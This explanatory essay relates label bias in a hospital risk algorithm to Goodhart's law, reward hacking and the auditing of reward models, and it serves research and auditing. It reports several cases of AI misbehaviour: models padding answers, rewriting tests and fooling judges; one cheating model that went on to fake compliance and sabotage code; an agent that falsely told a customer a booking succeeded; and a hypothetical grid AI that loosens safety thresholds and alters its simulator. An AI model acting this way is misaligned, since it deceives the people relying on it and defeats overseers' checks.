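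El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a general version of Goodhart's law. They call the law *weak* when optimizing the measure too far doesn't help the goal, and *strong* when it harms the goal. Which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the same question for human feedback. Developers usually penalize a policy for moving too far from the model it started as, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the reward. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors in the reward models they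 measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that those in future rewards may not be.

These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the goal is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, independence leads to the weak law, but they find that dependence can lead to the strong one. The errors in biased labels are often related to the goal. For example, the gap between a rater's opinion and an answer's real quality may be widest for sophisticated answers that are hard to check.

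For the two groups of patients, the error consists of normal noise and a fixed $1,801, so it is light-tailed. Each time the hospital raises the threshold, the patients above it are sicker on average. By the tail results, the cost label is safe to optimize, even though the low-spending group is sicker than the other group at every score. The theorems cover only the average outcome under extreme optimization, so they can't be used to detect an error that is unfair to one group if the average still rises.

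### One failure or two?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make the most direct argument for treating all such gaps as one problem. An AI system may have the wrong objective because its designers couldn't specify the right one, or because it learned the wrong lesson from limited data. They argue that both leave a discrepancy between measure and goal, and that strong enough optimization can exploit either. Unless somebody can describe the discrepancy mathematically, nobody can tell whether it will become harmful, or when. They therefore want a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems.

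Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on AI alignment, gives a reason to distinguish label bias from Goodhart's law by showing that an unbiased measure can still fail. Suppose someone must choose among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a typical error of $2. The other five are worth minus $20 each, with a typical error of $100. The errors average out to zero, but the action with the highest estimate will be one of the bad ones about 90% of the time, because their values are much more likely to be greatly overestimated. Adding more options makes this worse because it adds more chances for a large error.

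Some fairness researchers make the same distinction. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, classify a flawed target variable as measurement bias. In one of their examples, a lender's clerks are more lenient with men about deadlines, so women have more "late" payments on record. They apply Goodhart's law only to cases where developers force a model to satisfy a fairness metric and the metric then stops being a good sign of fairness.

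The case for two failures is stronger, because each can occur without the other. The ten actions go wrong under optimization without any label bias, and the cost label was biased even though nobody was pursuing it. The two failures also need different repairs. A limit on optimization could prevent someone from choosing the luckiest of a million estimates, but it would do little for patients in the low-spending group. Stopping a risk model's training early might lower r from 1 to 0.5 and halve the gap between the groups, but only by making the score worse at finding sick people in both. A better label would help patients in the low-spending group, but it wouldn't prevent upcoding if plans could still profit from changing what they record.

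Maier and colleagues are right, however, that a gap that is harmless now may not stay harmless. In favorable selection, an existing error in a measure can become expensive when enrollment depends on that measure. The risk depends on whether anyone, or anything, can change the feature behind the error. Rural patients in the clinic example lose $2,000 in measured need, and they would lose the same amount if the clinic relied on the score ten times as much. Raters who give half a point for every extra 100 words have a bias of the same mathematical form, and as long as a reward model only ranks existing answers, the length of those answers limits the damage. But a policy can vary the length of its answers, and if the reward model has learned the bonus and applies it at any length, 1,000 words of padding add five points.

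## What changes when a system is trained to score high on a flawed reward?

The health care algorithm scored patients the hospital already had, so its bias affected which of them got a nurse. In training, a policy generates the answers that the reward model scores, so an error in the reward can also change which answers get scored.

In group relative policy optimization, a common training method, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, say eight, and the reward model scores each one. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose seven plain answers score zero and one with 1,000 words of padding scores five, as in the earlier example of a bonus for length. The average is about 0.6, so training favors the padded answer. The next batch will probably contain more padding, which training will reinforce again.

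Training can find a flaw in the reward that nobody knows about, because one answer that happens to have the rewarded feature is enough. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the system gets a higher measured reward in ways that don't serve the target. The system doesn't have to intend to cheat.

### A penalty for moving away

The usual penalty on a policy for moving away from its starting point has a simple mathematical form. Write π₀ for the starting policy, π for the trained one, and r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. Training then looks for the policy that achieves

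$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers the trained policy produces. It is zero if the two policies are the same, and it grows as the trained policy makes answers that were rare under π₀ common. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a lower β means more *optimization pressure*.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that r − β log(π/π₀) must be the same for every answer, which gives

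$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the starting policy writes a plain answer a million times as often as a padded one, and the padded one scores five points higher. With the penalty weight β at 1, training multiplies the padded answer's odds relative to the plain one by e⁵, or about 148, so the plain answer is still about 6,700 times as common. At β = 0.25, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the padded answer becomes about 485 times as common as the plain one. Lowering the penalty weight can therefore turn a very rare hack into the usual answer.

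### Better, then worse

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three answers whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a feature with no value of its own, such as a confident tone. The worst answer has so much of this feature that it gets the highest reward, 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the best answer and 0.48 for the middle one. Gans calculates the average quality in the first and last rows of the table, and the other figures follow from the formula.

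| β | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

As β decreases down the table, the average reward keeps rising, but quality peaks near β = 0.035 and falls below its starting level once β is under about 0.008. Someone who saw only the rewards would have no reason to stop lowering β.

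Quality rises at first because the reward correctly ranks the two common answers, so training replaces the middle answer with the best one. Once the middle answer has almost disappeared, training can raise the reward only by replacing the best answer with the worst. More generally, as 1/β increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and quality among the answers the policy currently writes. Before training, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.88, which would look excellent in a test. Training changes the mix of answers but not the reward. At β = 0.005, almost all the answers are either the best or the worst, and the reward ranks those two in the wrong order.

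The bias in the cost label had no such turning point, because raising the threshold still selected sicker patients on average.

Using the reward only to choose among an unchanged policy's answers has the same problem. In *best-of-n* selection, the system draws n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. With Gans's three answers, the answer selected from four draws has an average quality of 0.84. With 20 draws the average is 0.73, slightly worse than a single random answer. With 100 it is 0.47, because the draws very likely include the worst answer, which has the highest reward.

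The danger comes from combining strong optimization with a flawed reward. Gans proves that if the reward equals true quality, training with this penalty never lowers average quality, whatever the value of β.

### Measuring overoptimization

Training past the point where true quality peaks is called *overoptimization*. It is difficult to measure because nobody can collect enough careful human judgments to track true quality throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by replacing the human raters with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model. They trained proxy reward models on comparisons labeled by the gold model, then optimized against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

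The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. If b is positive, the curve peaks and then returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak. In terms of KL itself, the policy loses its entire gain by the time it has gone about 7.4 times as far as it should have.

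Larger policies started out better and gained less from training, but they overoptimized by similar amounts and peaked at a similar distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty helped less than theory might suggest. It raised the proxy score at a given distance, but Gao and colleagues found no measurable improvement in the gold score at that distance. In their setup, its main benefit may have been to keep the policy from moving too far from where it started, which stopping early would also do.

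A reward can evidently be flawed even when it isn't a separate model. Some newer methods train a policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods well when GPT-4's verdicts stand in for the gold score. It also reports that smaller models and models with tighter KL limits relied more on simple features such as length.

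Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached before choosing from more answers stopped helping.

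Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. A developer should therefore raise K only about as fast as log M. A lower K wastes some of the data, and a higher one risks overoptimization. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

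For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the general finding that more data brings sharply diminishing returns. The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they propose testing policy training and human preferences next.

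These experiments don't test label bias. The gold model provides the labels and also scores the results, so the labels have no systematic error, and the proxies fail only because they copy the gold model imperfectly. Human raters add a second discrepancy, between what they approve of and what is good. Far more data would bring the reward model closer to the raters, and a policy could then be optimized further before their approval began to fall. But quality might have peaked long before that, and the approval ratings wouldn't show it.

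### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of quality. They told the model to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No," but the reward didn't depend on whether it did so or whether the answer was right.

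The average training reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. A separate measure of true reward, which the researchers recorded but didn't use for training, stayed close to zero. The results on 320 new questions were as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, among questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
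| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The true reward showed little of this collapse. It gave one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for no answer. A model could therefore score near zero by guessing, since right and wrong answers would roughly cancel out, or by saying nothing useful. The model's average score fell only from 0.10 before training to about 0.04 afterward, although the share of questions it answered correctly fell from half to one in fourteen.

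The model may not have learned to avoid answering. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long, and the reward for length kept increasing beyond that limit. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so the limit may have cut off the last line. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell which happened, and that testing the model with a higher limit would settle it. The higher accuracy on answered questions is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability, because it rests on only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, this accuracy fell from 54% to 20%, but the model gave only five answers after training.

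Unlike in Gans's example, quality showed no sign of rising first. On the smaller set, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, out of 476 steps. Early training can improve the answers when the reward is based on human ratings, because such a reward contains a lot of information about quality. This reward contained almost none, which makes the experiment an extreme case. It is also a single run with one model and one set of weights, so it shows how badly a crude reward can fail, not how quickly a typical one does.

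### From one hack to wider misbehavior

A cost model that underrates sick patients only scores patients. A language model, however, uses the same parameters to write code, give advice and operate software, so training it on one task can affect its behavior in the others.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews a wide range of hacks. The simplest add surface features that tend to raise scores, such as length or flattery. A model can also invent reasoning to support an answer that a checker will accept, or write in ways that exploit an AI judge's weaknesses. If it has access to the testing software, it can rewrite the tests. The survey attributes these hacks to rewards giving many different behaviors the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may earn equal rewards, and training will favor whichever is easier to produce.

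The survey also argues that harmless-looking shortcuts can develop into deception and attempts to get around oversight. In the best-known experiment on this, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users, faking compliance and trying to sabotage code. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

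The researchers deliberately made cheating likely, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. One of their remedies suggests why the misbehavior spread beyond cheating. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior disappeared. Cheating was rewarded in both cases, so the reward alone can't have caused the spread. The misbehavior spread only when cheating broke the instructions. The health care case has no equivalent, since the cost model learned no general lesson from being wrong about illness.

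Reward hacking can also distort measurements of what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This is called the model's *time horizon*. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

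For example, suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of four-hour tasks but cheats in a third of those passes. Its horizon is more than four hours if the evaluator accepts every pass, but less than four hours if cheating counts as failure, because the success rate falls to 40%. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. METR's finding shows that a passed test, like a medical bill, is a record that can differ from what it stands for, but it doesn't show that training on a flawed reward caused the cheating.

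### Does enough capability make a flawed reward catastrophic?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent will almost inevitably cause a disaster if its reward is flawed and depends only on outcomes. In the paper's example, an AI system maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the system loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Both steps raise the reward and make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

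Their definition of catastrophe compares an outcome's value with two reference points. The first is the value of a policy that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, useless but doing little harm. The second is the value of what happens when a very capable agent pursues a randomly chosen goal. They expect this to be far worse, since the agent may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between these two.

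Write r* for what the designer wants and r̂ for the reward the agent receives. The theorem gives the minimum amount of information about r*, in bits, that r̂ must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D(V\,\|\,v)$$

Here V is the threshold, v is slightly above the value of pursuing a random goal, and D measures how different they are, using the KL divergence between two coin flips with V and v as their probabilities of heads. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. When p is small, the designer has to describe a great many good outcomes, because they can't know in advance which ones will be possible.

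How much the theorem matters in practice depends almost entirely on how small p is. With invented values of V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the reward must contain at least 2.3 billion bits about the designer's wishes. Each preference comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons, thousands of times the 300,000 in the largest data set that Aouad and colleagues used. But if p is 0.5, fewer than five bits might be enough.

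How small p is depends in turn on an assumption about learning. The theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of every other, so an agent that learns that one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which similar outcomes form groups with the same value. There, p is the chance of reaching some outcome in a given group. They argue that it may still be tiny, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. If instead a large group of good outcomes, such as all the ways a grid can run safely for a year, nearly always contains at least one that the agent can reach, p is large and the requirement almost disappears.

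It is also a poor assumption that outcomes are completely independent for a language model, because the model has already been trained on text. It learned about people's values from that text, although the trained policy won't necessarily act on what it learned.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest possible reward. Current training is far from meeting these conditions. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early and then freeze the model's parameters, so a deployed system isn't explicitly maximizing anything. They leave open whether it could still behave as if it were.

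Their paper also includes a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law." Under mild conditions, even if the designer can communicate only a very small amount of information about what they want, there is some reward and some level of optimization pressure that does better than the uninformed policy. The theorem doesn't show how to find them, and it doesn't imply that every flawed reward will help. But it is consistent with the rise in quality in Gans's example and with the gains that Gao and colleagues measured before their gold scores declined.

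The evidence that moderate training helps is therefore compatible with the catastrophe theorem, because they concern different amounts of optimization. The experiments show that training on an imperfect reward often helps for a while. They can't show that the later decline will stay mild in a system with far more ways to raise its reward, since the largest losses they could detect were low scores on chatbot answers. The theorem covers such a system, but only by assuming away most of what it might have learned about human values. It is a good argument against optimizing a fixed reward without limit, but a much weaker argument that any particular system is close to catastrophe.

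Developers don't have to assume a fixed reward. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers keep correcting the reward as they see what the agent does, and the theorem doesn't rule out this approach. OpenAI did something similar when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, but that problem was visible in ordinary conversations. The operators of the imaginary grid, by contrast, would see fewer outages and a perfect record in the simulator until the blackout.

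## Which auditing lessons carry over to reward models?

The operators of the imaginary grid would need evidence from outside the simulator to discover the danger, because the system's reward depends on the simulator. The health care study used diagnoses and laboratory results for this purpose. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) turned the study's method into a guide for hospitals, insurers and regulators.

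### The audit in four steps

The guide also covers how to list an organization's algorithms and who should oversee them, but its core is a test for biased labels.

1. Obtain the model's scores and find out exactly which variable it predicts.
2. Find a measure of the target that the label didn't produce, such as blood pressure when the label is cost.
3. Compare that measure across groups of people with the same score.
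4. If there is a gap, find out whether the label caused it, ideally by retraining on another label and changing nothing else.

Even the first step of an audit, finding out which variable the algorithm predicts, can be difficult. Obermeyer and colleagues imagine an auditor who puts this question to a hospital team. The team's leader answers "risk", and the auditor learns only from the developer's promotional material that risk means next year's medical costs.

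The third step is to compare groups at equal scores, as the health care study did. The comparison can be drawn as a chart with the score on the horizontal axis, the measure of the target on the vertical axis, and one line for each group. A gap between the lines is a sign of bias.

The second step separates this audit from an ordinary accuracy check. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs, have performed poorly in Black patients, probably because their developers relied mostly on data from White patients. Checking accuracy by group can reveal that fault because blood oxygen is the right thing to measure, but it can't reveal that a label measures the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues found biased labels far more often than faults like the oximeters'.

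### Short and long answers with equal rewards

The same test works on a reward model that scores answers to math problems, because an auditor can compare each answer with a known solution. In this invented example, a correct answer scores two points more than a wrong one, and an answer with 100 extra words scores half a point more than a short one. The rest of the score is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point, and half the answers of each length are correct. The table shows the share of answers that would be correct at each reward.

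| Reward | Short answers correct | Long answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% |

The reward underrates short answers, much as the cost model underrated Black patients' needs. The gap in correctness between short and long answers with the same reward almost disappears at a reward of 3, where nearly every answer is correct, although the length bonus is still half a point. An auditor who looked only at the highest rewards could miss the bias.

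The test can also show a gap when the reward model is unbiased. Suppose the model gives no bonus for length, but 60% of the short answers are correct and only 40% of the long ones. A reward of 1 is halfway between the typical scores of right and wrong answers, so both kinds are equally likely to receive it. Among answers with that reward, 60% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones will therefore be correct, a gap of 20 points. The difference in average health between Black and White patients created the same complication. The auditor can avoid this by choosing equal numbers of right and wrong answers of each length, or by rewriting the same answer at two lengths and scoring both. No hospital could vary a patient's race as the second method varies length, so in this respect reward models are easier to audit than risk scores.

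Accuracy at predicting raters' choices can't replace the test. Suppose raters with the half-point preference for length compare two wrong answers that differ only in length. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they choose the longer one 62% of the time. A reward model that always predicts the longer answer will be right that often, while one without the bias has to guess and will be right 50% of the time, so the accuracy check favors the biased model. The biased model would also pass a calibration check, because it gives the longer answer a 62% chance and raters choose it that often. The cost model passed its check against costs for the same reason.

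To trace a gap to the label, an auditor can start with the raters' choices. If raters also favor the longer of two equally correct answers, the bias is at least present in the labels. Otherwise, the reward model probably acquired it elsewhere. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models and found that the underlying language model sometimes mattered much more than the preference data. In math, reward models built on a small Qwen model beat some built on Llama models ten times its size. Retraining the reward model on new ratings of the same answers would settle whether the bias came from the labels.

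### What the main benchmark measures

RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six areas. For most prompts, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and it succeeds if the good answer gets the highest score. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model in the published results averaged 84.1%, but its scores ranged from 98.4% on recognizing answers that stay on topic to 66.3% on following precise instructions.

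The benchmark tests correctness rather than agreement with raters, so it includes the second step of the audit. Its measure is more independent in some areas than in others. A computer program can check whether an answer avoids the letter "u," and the researchers verified every math problem by hand. But for factual accuracy, they relied on spot checks and two language models that had to agree. If both models mistake confident writing for accurate writing, the benchmark will have the same bias.

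A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance better in some uses than in others. Across 113 reward models, the average score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at choosing the best of 16 answers. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. Very low scores roughly predicted poor results, but models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models gave much worse results when they and the policy started from different versions of the same language model.

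The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. Their experiment may understate the danger of overoptimization because they reported each policy at its best point in training, so the results wouldn't show any later decline in quality.

An average score also leaves out the third step, the comparison between groups. A reward model could be right 90% of the time when the better answer is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter. With equal numbers of each, its average would be 75%, the same as that of a model with no length bias that is right 75% of the time in both cases. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports the two accuracies separately, an improvement that takes little extra work.

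The benchmark may reward shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the benchmark's answers for surface features that distinguish good answers from bad ones. In the part about staying on topic, nine of the ten strongest features didn't depend on particular words, and the bad answers tended to be longer and more heavily formatted. A reward model that gave lower scores to long, heavily formatted answers could therefore do well there without assessing relevance. The search didn't test any reward models, so it doesn't show that any of them use this shortcut.

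### Audits that hold correctness fixed

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the worked example. They had a language model write a wrong answer and a correct answer to each of a set of grade-school math problems. The wrong answers averaged 184 words and the correct ones 171. The researchers then had the model expand the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or expanded.

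None of the five reward models met that standard, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. An older model could barely distinguish correct from incorrect answers of ordinary length, but it favored the correct answer when that answer was longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data meant to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suspect that such efforts can overcorrect. An auditor who tested only for a preference for long answers would have missed the bias toward short ones.

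The same study tested tone by adding an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when only the correct answer was hedged. That bias could lead a policy to express unwarranted certainty.

*SteerRM* (2026) cites similar results from another benchmark, RM-Bench, where many reward models scored close to chance on the hardest test, which controls for writing style. The evidence that reward models rely on surface features is therefore fairly strong, at least for models that researchers can download and tasks with answers they can check.

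### When an AI judge passes a failure

Developers also use language models to judge AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The judge reads a record of what the agent did and decides whether the agent succeeded. This takes less work than checking the outcome, and is sometimes safer, since a live check might mean placing an order or issuing a refund.

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (August 2026), Quinn, Dylan and colleagues compared AI judges' verdicts on agents' work with recorded outcomes. The agents handled simulated customer service requests, and a task counted as a success only if the database ended up in the correct state. Two judges used the same model, one with general instructions and the other with instructions developed automatically from examples with known outcomes. The researchers tested both judges on 62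 tasks, 52 of which the agents had failed.

| | General instructions | Instructions from known outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the judge passed | 9 of 52 | 6 of 52 |
| Successes that the judge passed | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Share of all passes that were false | 82% | 75% |

In one case, the booking system rejected a reservation because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer it had booked the flight. The first judge passed the agent's response and the second didn't.

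Quinn and colleagues say the new instructions led to false passes about half as often, but the number fell from nine to six, which is a reduction of one third and a difference of only three tasks. Overall agreement with the recorded outcomes did not differ significantly between the judges. In a second test, with simulated shopping, the first judge passed 23 of 47 failures and the second passed 22. The study offers little evidence that the new instructions work much better. The last row of the table is more informative because it shows how little a pass from either judge meant. However, both judges used a small model with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger judge might do much better.

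The false-pass rate alone can also mislead. A judge that marked every task as failed would have no false passes and agree with the outcomes 84% of the time, but it could not identify good agents. How to weigh false passes against false failures depends on the decision, as Obermeyer and colleagues explain with hospital triage. Sending a healthy patient for a quick examination takes little time, while leaving a critically ill one in the waiting room can be fatal. False passes matter especially in training, because a policy can learn what earns them and produce more.

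### When there is no answer key

Most of these audits work because someone can check whether an answer is correct. A reward model with no length bias in math may still have one in advice about divorce, and testing more math problems won't reveal it.

Obermeyer and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem in an emergency department whose records had no variable for urgency. They asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they wouldn't want to miss, and translated the list into diagnoses and test results. Checking the existing triage system against these showed that it caught critical conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients. For divorce advice, family lawyers and counselors could list serious mistakes, such as giving the wrong deadline, and check a sample of answers for them. They would probably agree on such a list more easily than on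 which of two answers is better overall.

Experts can also re-rate a sample with more time and better information. This needn't be very expensive. In the worked example, among answers with a reward of 2, 88% of short ones and 73% of long ones were correct. With about 105 answers of each length, an auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual standard of statistical significance. But expert ratings help only if the experts don't share the original raters' weaknesses. For example, a rating from a lawyer with an hour to check a deadline is a better test than one from a second rater with three minutes.

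Another option is to measure delayed outcomes, such as whether a user still considers the advice good a month later. But only some users will report back, and those who regret following bad advice may be more or less likely to do so. Obermeyer and colleagues describe a similar gap in diabetes data, where patients without a blood test might be healthy or might lack access to a doctor. One of their partners planned to send home testing kits to people with a high predicted risk who had never had the test. An AI company could likewise contact a random sample of users instead of waiting for complaints. It would need many cases, though, because the outcome of a divorce, for example, depends on much more than one chatbot answer.

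These methods use several imperfect measures, and the case for bias is stronger when they agree. If experts, delayed outcomes and checks for specific mistakes all favor the short answers at equal reward, a fault in one measure is unlikely to explain the gap. If they conflict, the developers may first have to decide what they want from an answer.

### Which answers form a group?

An audit of a hospital algorithm can start with characteristics such as race, sex and income, some of which the law protects. There is no similar standard list for the answers that a reward model scores. Answers differ in length, tone, formatting, jargon, flattery and many other ways, and a policy trained on those scores may exploit a difference that nobody has identified.

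A model's preference for a feature is not enough to show bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the models it tested preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. Readers may benefit from structure, so these rates alone don't show which preference does more harm.

Software can help look for features that nobody thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why one answer got a higher reward than another. It then tested each proposed feature by adding it to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the reward model responds to that feature, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

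Across three reward models, between 38% and 48% of the trained system's proposals passed the rewriting test in both directions, compared with 19% to 23% for a method that used a fixed list of features. More than half still failed, so the test is essential. A rewrite can also change more than intended, such as adding a mistake along with extra length, so an auditor should check the new answers for correctness.

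An automatic search for biases also creates a statistical problem. Testing 100 harmless features at the usual 5% significance level would produce about five false alarms, so an auditor should confirm any finding on answers not used in the search. Somebody still has to decide which features are biases. He et al. select those that seem unrelated to an answer's real quality, which again requires a view of what quality is.

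### When the policy leaves the audit set

An *audit set* is the fixed collection of answers on which an auditor checks a reward model. If none of its answers is longer than 500 words and training then leads the policy to write 1,500, the audit has not tested how the reward model treats answers of that length. Even without training, choosing the highest-scoring answers changes which answers matter, so *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) measures length bias among the answers that best-of-n selection picks rather than across the whole audit set.

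Obermeyer and colleagues recommend routine audits of hospital algorithms because the data can change, for example when a hospital buys new imaging equipment. The answers a reward model scores change faster, because training updates the policy that writes them, so developers would need to repeat the audit on the policy's latest answers. Sampling heavily from high-reward answers makes sense because training will make such answers more common.

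Auditors can also try to find exploits before the policy does. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the Hacker, to get high rewards by exploiting a fixed reward model. They trained a second model, the Auditor, to recognize the exploits from the numbers the reward model computes internally before it produces a score. The Hacker also earned reward for escaping detection, so the Auditor had to keep learning.

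The researchers then selected 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits that all had high rewards. The average rewards were 0.91 and 0.89, so the score barely distinguished them. The Auditor's average probability that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which saw only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. The reward model's internal activity therefore contained information that its final score left out.

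Using the Auditor to reduce suspicious rewards during training also helped. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%. Training with the Auditor raised it to only 36.4%, and the helpfulness score was almost as high as with ordinary training.

An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit could miss another. The researchers measured detection by how often an Auditor ranked a random genuine answer above a random exploit, where guessing gives 50%. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length exploits scored at least 75% on the other kind. When either the training or the test involved cheating on programming tasks, the score was only 55% to 62%.

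A more basic limit is that Beigi and colleagues took their examples of genuine answers from those that raters preferred. They checked those answers against other measures where they could, but acknowledge that the method may miss problems in the preference data itself. If raters consistently preferred confident errors and no other measure exposed them, the Auditor would learn to classify those errors as genuine. It is therefore better suited to catching a policy that exploits the reward model's mistakes than to finding label bias. Finding label bias still requires a measure that the raters didn't produce.

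### Who can see the reward?

The hospital used its scores to choose patients, so it could share them with the health care researchers. AI companies use reward scores during training and give customers only the finished chatbot, so customers have no scores to share with researchers.

Fein and colleagues studied only reward models that are available for download. Malik and colleagues also tested commercial models such as Gemini and Claude, but only by asking them to judge answers. The companies may have trained those models with very different rewards, and we can learn little about those rewards from these audits.

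Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that organizations have third parties conduct or oversee audits, and that accreditors certify organizations that complete one. How useful an outside audit of a reward model can be depends on what the company shares with the auditor.

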